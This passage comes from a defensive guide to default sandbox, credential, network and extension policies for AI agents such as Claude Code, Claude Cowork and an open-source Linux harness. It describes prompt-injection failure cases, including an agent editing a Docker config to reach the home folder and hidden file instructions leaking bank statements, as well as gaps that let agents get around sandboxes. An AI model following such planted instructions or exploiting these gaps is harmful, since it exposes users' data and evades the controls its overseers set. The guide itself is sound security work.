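Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so the administrator has to require it. Anthropic recommends three settings for this. The first turns the sandbox on. The second prevents Claude Code from starting if the sandbox can't run, because otherwise it would run commands unsandboxed. The third stops the agent from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox. The table assumes the company uses Macs.

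| Access | Default | Who writes the policy | What enforces it | Who may make an exception | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Commands can write only in the project and temporary folders, and can't read the user's other files | Administrator | macOS for commands; Claude Code for its own file tools | Administrator for reading; developers can also add writable folders | Failed builds per project; folders that developers add |
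| Credentials | Key folders closed; commands get placeholders for the tokens they need | Administrator | macOS for files; Claude Code's proxy for tokens | Administrator | Attempts to use planted fake keys |
| Network | Listed addresses only | Administrator | macOS and the proxy for commands; Claude Code for its web tools | Administrator, one address at a time | Refused connections, by address and project |
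| Extensions | Approved MCP servers only | Administrator | Claude Code, which controls whether a server loads but not what it does | Administrator | Servers that developers request |
| Irreversible actions | The agent's login can't change live systems or rewrite shared code history | Owner of each system | The remote service, through the login's permissions | Owner of the system, for one change | Refused attempts; restores from backup |

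The first three rows each need two sets of rules because the sandbox covers only shell commands. If an administrator blocks shell commands from accessing a folder, Claude Code's own file-reading tool can still open it unless a permission rule blocks that too. The sandbox also has no built-in list of places where programs store credentials, so the administrator has to specify them.

Placeholders let a command use a token without holding it. The command sends the placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real token, but only in requests to hosts the administrator has chosen. Someone who steals the placeholder doesn't get the token, but an attacker who steers the agent can still misuse the token at those hosts, so it should have narrow permissions too. The feature requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, which is still an experimental option.

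By default, the proxy checks only the hostname a command requests. Anthropic warns that hostile code may therefore be able to disguise its real destination.

If the administrator doesn't lock the list of addresses, Claude Code can ask about new ones, and a "yes" lasts for the rest of the session. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* objects to reusing approvals because an attacker can exploit one that the user gave for a good reason. But asking every time would produce more of the prompts that people stop reading. On a company laptop, a locked list avoids both problems if the administrator responds quickly when it blocks someone's work. Administrators can deliver settings from Anthropic's servers, and Claude Code checks for changes every hour.

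For extensions, the administrator must both supply a list of approved MCP servers and lock it. Anthropic explains that if the lock is on but no list exists, every server loads unless a rule bans it. An administrator could easily believe that the lock alone blocks them all.

A company that uses Codex can set similar limits. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes rules that block access to folders, restrict MCP servers, and forbid certain commands or require approval for them. As of June 2026, if Codex couldn't download the rules from OpenAI's service and had no valid saved copy, it ran without them. An administrator can avoid this by installing the rules on the laptop.

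When Claude Code runs directly on Windows, no party can enforce the first two rows for commands. Claude Code's sandbox, including its network restrictions, doesn't support Windows, and in October 2026 Millward still listed Claude Code among the products that would support Microsoft's containers later. The company can move Claude Code into a container, a virtual machine or the Windows Subsystem for Linux. The Linux subsystem hides the agent's processes from security software running on Windows, so the company would need separate monitoring inside Linux.

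The most likely failure on a Mac starts with a routine exception for Docker, a tool that many programmers use to run software in containers. Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox, so a developer adds its commands to the list that run outside. The agent then follows hostile instructions in a downloaded package and edits the project's Docker configuration so that a container can open the developer's home folder. The agent is allowed to edit that file because it is in the project, and the next Docker command runs with the developer's full access.

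An administrator can't lock the list of excluded commands, but can require approval for Docker commands in every mode. If the same broad exclusion appears in more and more developers' settings files, the sandbox is blocking common work, and the administrator should find a narrower way to allow it.

### Claude Cowork on a home computer

The owner of a home computer may have administrator rights without knowing what a safe policy is. The harness maker is the best choice for most rows here under the four tests for assigning a default, because it knows the product and can enforce its limits with the operating system's virtual machine.

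| Access | Default | Who writes the policy | What enforces it | Who may make an exception | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | One folder that the user picks, with no permission to delete | Harness maker; the user picks the folder | Virtual machine | User, one folder at a time | Share of sessions with a whole Documents folder open; files that users restore |
| Credentials | Passwords stay outside the virtual machine; the agent gets a temporary token | Harness maker | Virtual machine | Nobody | Attempts to use a token outside its session |
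| Network | Approved addresses, and only the session's own account at Anthropic | Harness maker | Cowork's network proxies | Harness maker; the user, by adding a connector | Uploads that the proxy refuses |
| Extensions | No local extensions; reviewed online connectors only | Harness maker | No party today, once a user has installed a local extension | User | Share of users who install local extensions; harm involving them |
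| Irreversible actions | The agent prepares messages and payments; the user sends them | Harness maker | The harness, by offering no tool that sends or pays; no party today if the agent clicks in other apps | User, for one action | Drafts that users correct; payments that they dispute |

Access to one folder is narrower than what Windows allowed its own agent in late 2025. Windows Latest (2025) reported that agents in Microsoft's Agent Workspace could use six standard folders in the user's profile, but nothing else there unless the user granted it. That limit protects the places where programs keep passwords, but not a tax return in Documents, which may be the most valuable file on a home computer.

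According to SecurityWeek, when an administrator turned the workspace on, it was turned on for everyone who used the computer. Each account should have its own setting, so that a parent who wants to try the feature doesn't have to enable it for the children.

Removing permission to delete prevents one kind of accident, but an agent that can edit a letter can still erase all its text. The harness should therefore save a copy before each change and keep it where the agent can't write.

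Local extensions run outside Cowork's virtual machine, and Anthropic lets administrators decide which ones to allow. A home user has no administrator. Online connectors don't run on the user's computer. Their owners can change what they do after the user has approved them, but Anthropic continually reviews the ones in its directory. A company with programmers may prefer local extensions because it can read their code and stay on one version. That advantage means little to a home user, so reviewed connectors are the safer default for home use.

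A rule about payments is easy to enforce when the agent can pay only through a special tool, but much harder when it can operate a shopping site with the mouse. In Claude Code, Anthropic controls this kind of screen use with permission prompts for each app. Permission to use a browser is weak evidence that the user wants a particular purchase. Until a harness can reliably identify the click that makes a payment, the default should keep agents out of shopping and banking apps.

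The most likely failure is that the user gives the agent access to far too many files. Someone who wants help with one spreadsheet picks the whole Documents folder because that is quicker. The folder also holds bank statements and a downloaded file with hidden instructions, which lead the agent to copy details from the statements into a document that the user later shares. The virtual machine works correctly but doesn't prevent this, because the user allowed access to the whole folder.

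An agent that opens files unrelated to the request may have too much access. A home user can't be expected to search logs for this, so Cowork should show a short list of the files the agent opened, with any from outside the spreadsheet's subfolder at the top. If many users pick their whole Documents folder, the maker should change the folder picker to suggest a smaller one.

### An open-source harness on Linux

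An open-weight model may have lost its safety training, so the harness's maintainers should choose limits that don't depend on that training. They can put the whole harness in a sandbox, including its file tools and extensions. NVIDIA recommends this because harnesses often leave extensions and startup scripts outside the sandbox.

Maintainers don't have to build the sandbox themselves. Anthropic has published the code of the one in Claude Code, which works on Linux like this:

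1. Bubblewrap starts a program that can write only in the folders on a list. By default, the program can still read almost everything on the computer.
2. The kernel gives the program a separate network space with no connection to the outside.
3. A relay passes the program's requests to a proxy that runs outside the sandbox.
4. The proxy forwards requests to approved addresses and refuses the rest.

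A program that ignores the proxy can't connect, which is safe but breaks most database clients. To get the stricter file default in the table below, maintainers also have to add rules that restrict reading.

| Access | Default | Who writes the policy | What enforces it | Who may make an exception | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | The harness can write only in the project folder, and read only that folder and the programs it needs | Harness maintainers | Linux kernel | User, in a settings file outside the sandbox | Result of a test write at each start; failed builds |
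| Credentials | None at the start; a short-lived token for each task that needs one | Harness maintainers | Linux kernel for files; the service that issues the token | User, for one project | Age and permissions of tokens in the sandbox |
| Network | Listed addresses and the model's own port | Harness maintainers | Linux kernel and the proxy | User, one address at a time | Refused connections, by address |
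| Extensions | Run inside the harness's sandbox | Harness maintainers | Linux kernel | User, for one extension | Extensions that fail unless they run outside |
| Irreversible actions | The harness asks before the agent sends, publishes or pays | Harness maintainers | No party today, if a script can use the same login | User, for one action | Actions at the remote service with no matching approval |

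The model can run outside the sandbox because it only receives and returns text, but the harness then needs a connection to it. The proxy should allow only the port the model uses. Opening every port on the computer would be easier to configure, but would also expose any database or debugging tool that accepts local connections without a password.

Maintainers could also use Microsoft's containers. A version of Microsoft's project page from before the October release lists bubblewrap among the Linux options. Using an established component is sensible for a small project.

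Bubblewrap still shares the computer's kernel, so a serious kernel flaw could let an agent escape the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends a virtual machine for this reason and says the delay it adds is often modest compared with the model's response time. It also recommends rebuilding long-lived sandboxes regularly, such as weekly, because old tokens and code accumulate in them. Bubblewrap is a reasonable default for a hobby project with no credentials, but an agent that runs strangers' code all day should have a virtual machine.

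The harness cannot reliably enforce the limit in the row on irreversible actions. It can ask for approval before the agent uses its email tool, but a script inside the sandbox may be able to send the same email with the same login. Some services offer logins that can save drafts but not send them, and the user should choose one where possible. A company can assign somebody to set up such logins for every system, but an individual has to find out what each service offers.

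The most likely failure is that the sandbox never starts and the harness runs the agent without it. Since version 24.04, Ubuntu, a popular Linux distribution, has by default blocked bubblewrap from creating the isolated spaces it needs. Ubuntu's security default can therefore disable the agent's sandbox until the user installs a rule that exempts bubblewrap. If the harness only warns the user and continues, as Claude Code does by default, the agent runs with the user's full access and everything seems to work.

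The harness should refuse to start instead. It should also test the sandbox each time it starts, by running a command the way the agent would and having it try to create a file in the user's home folder. If the file appears, the sandbox isn't working.
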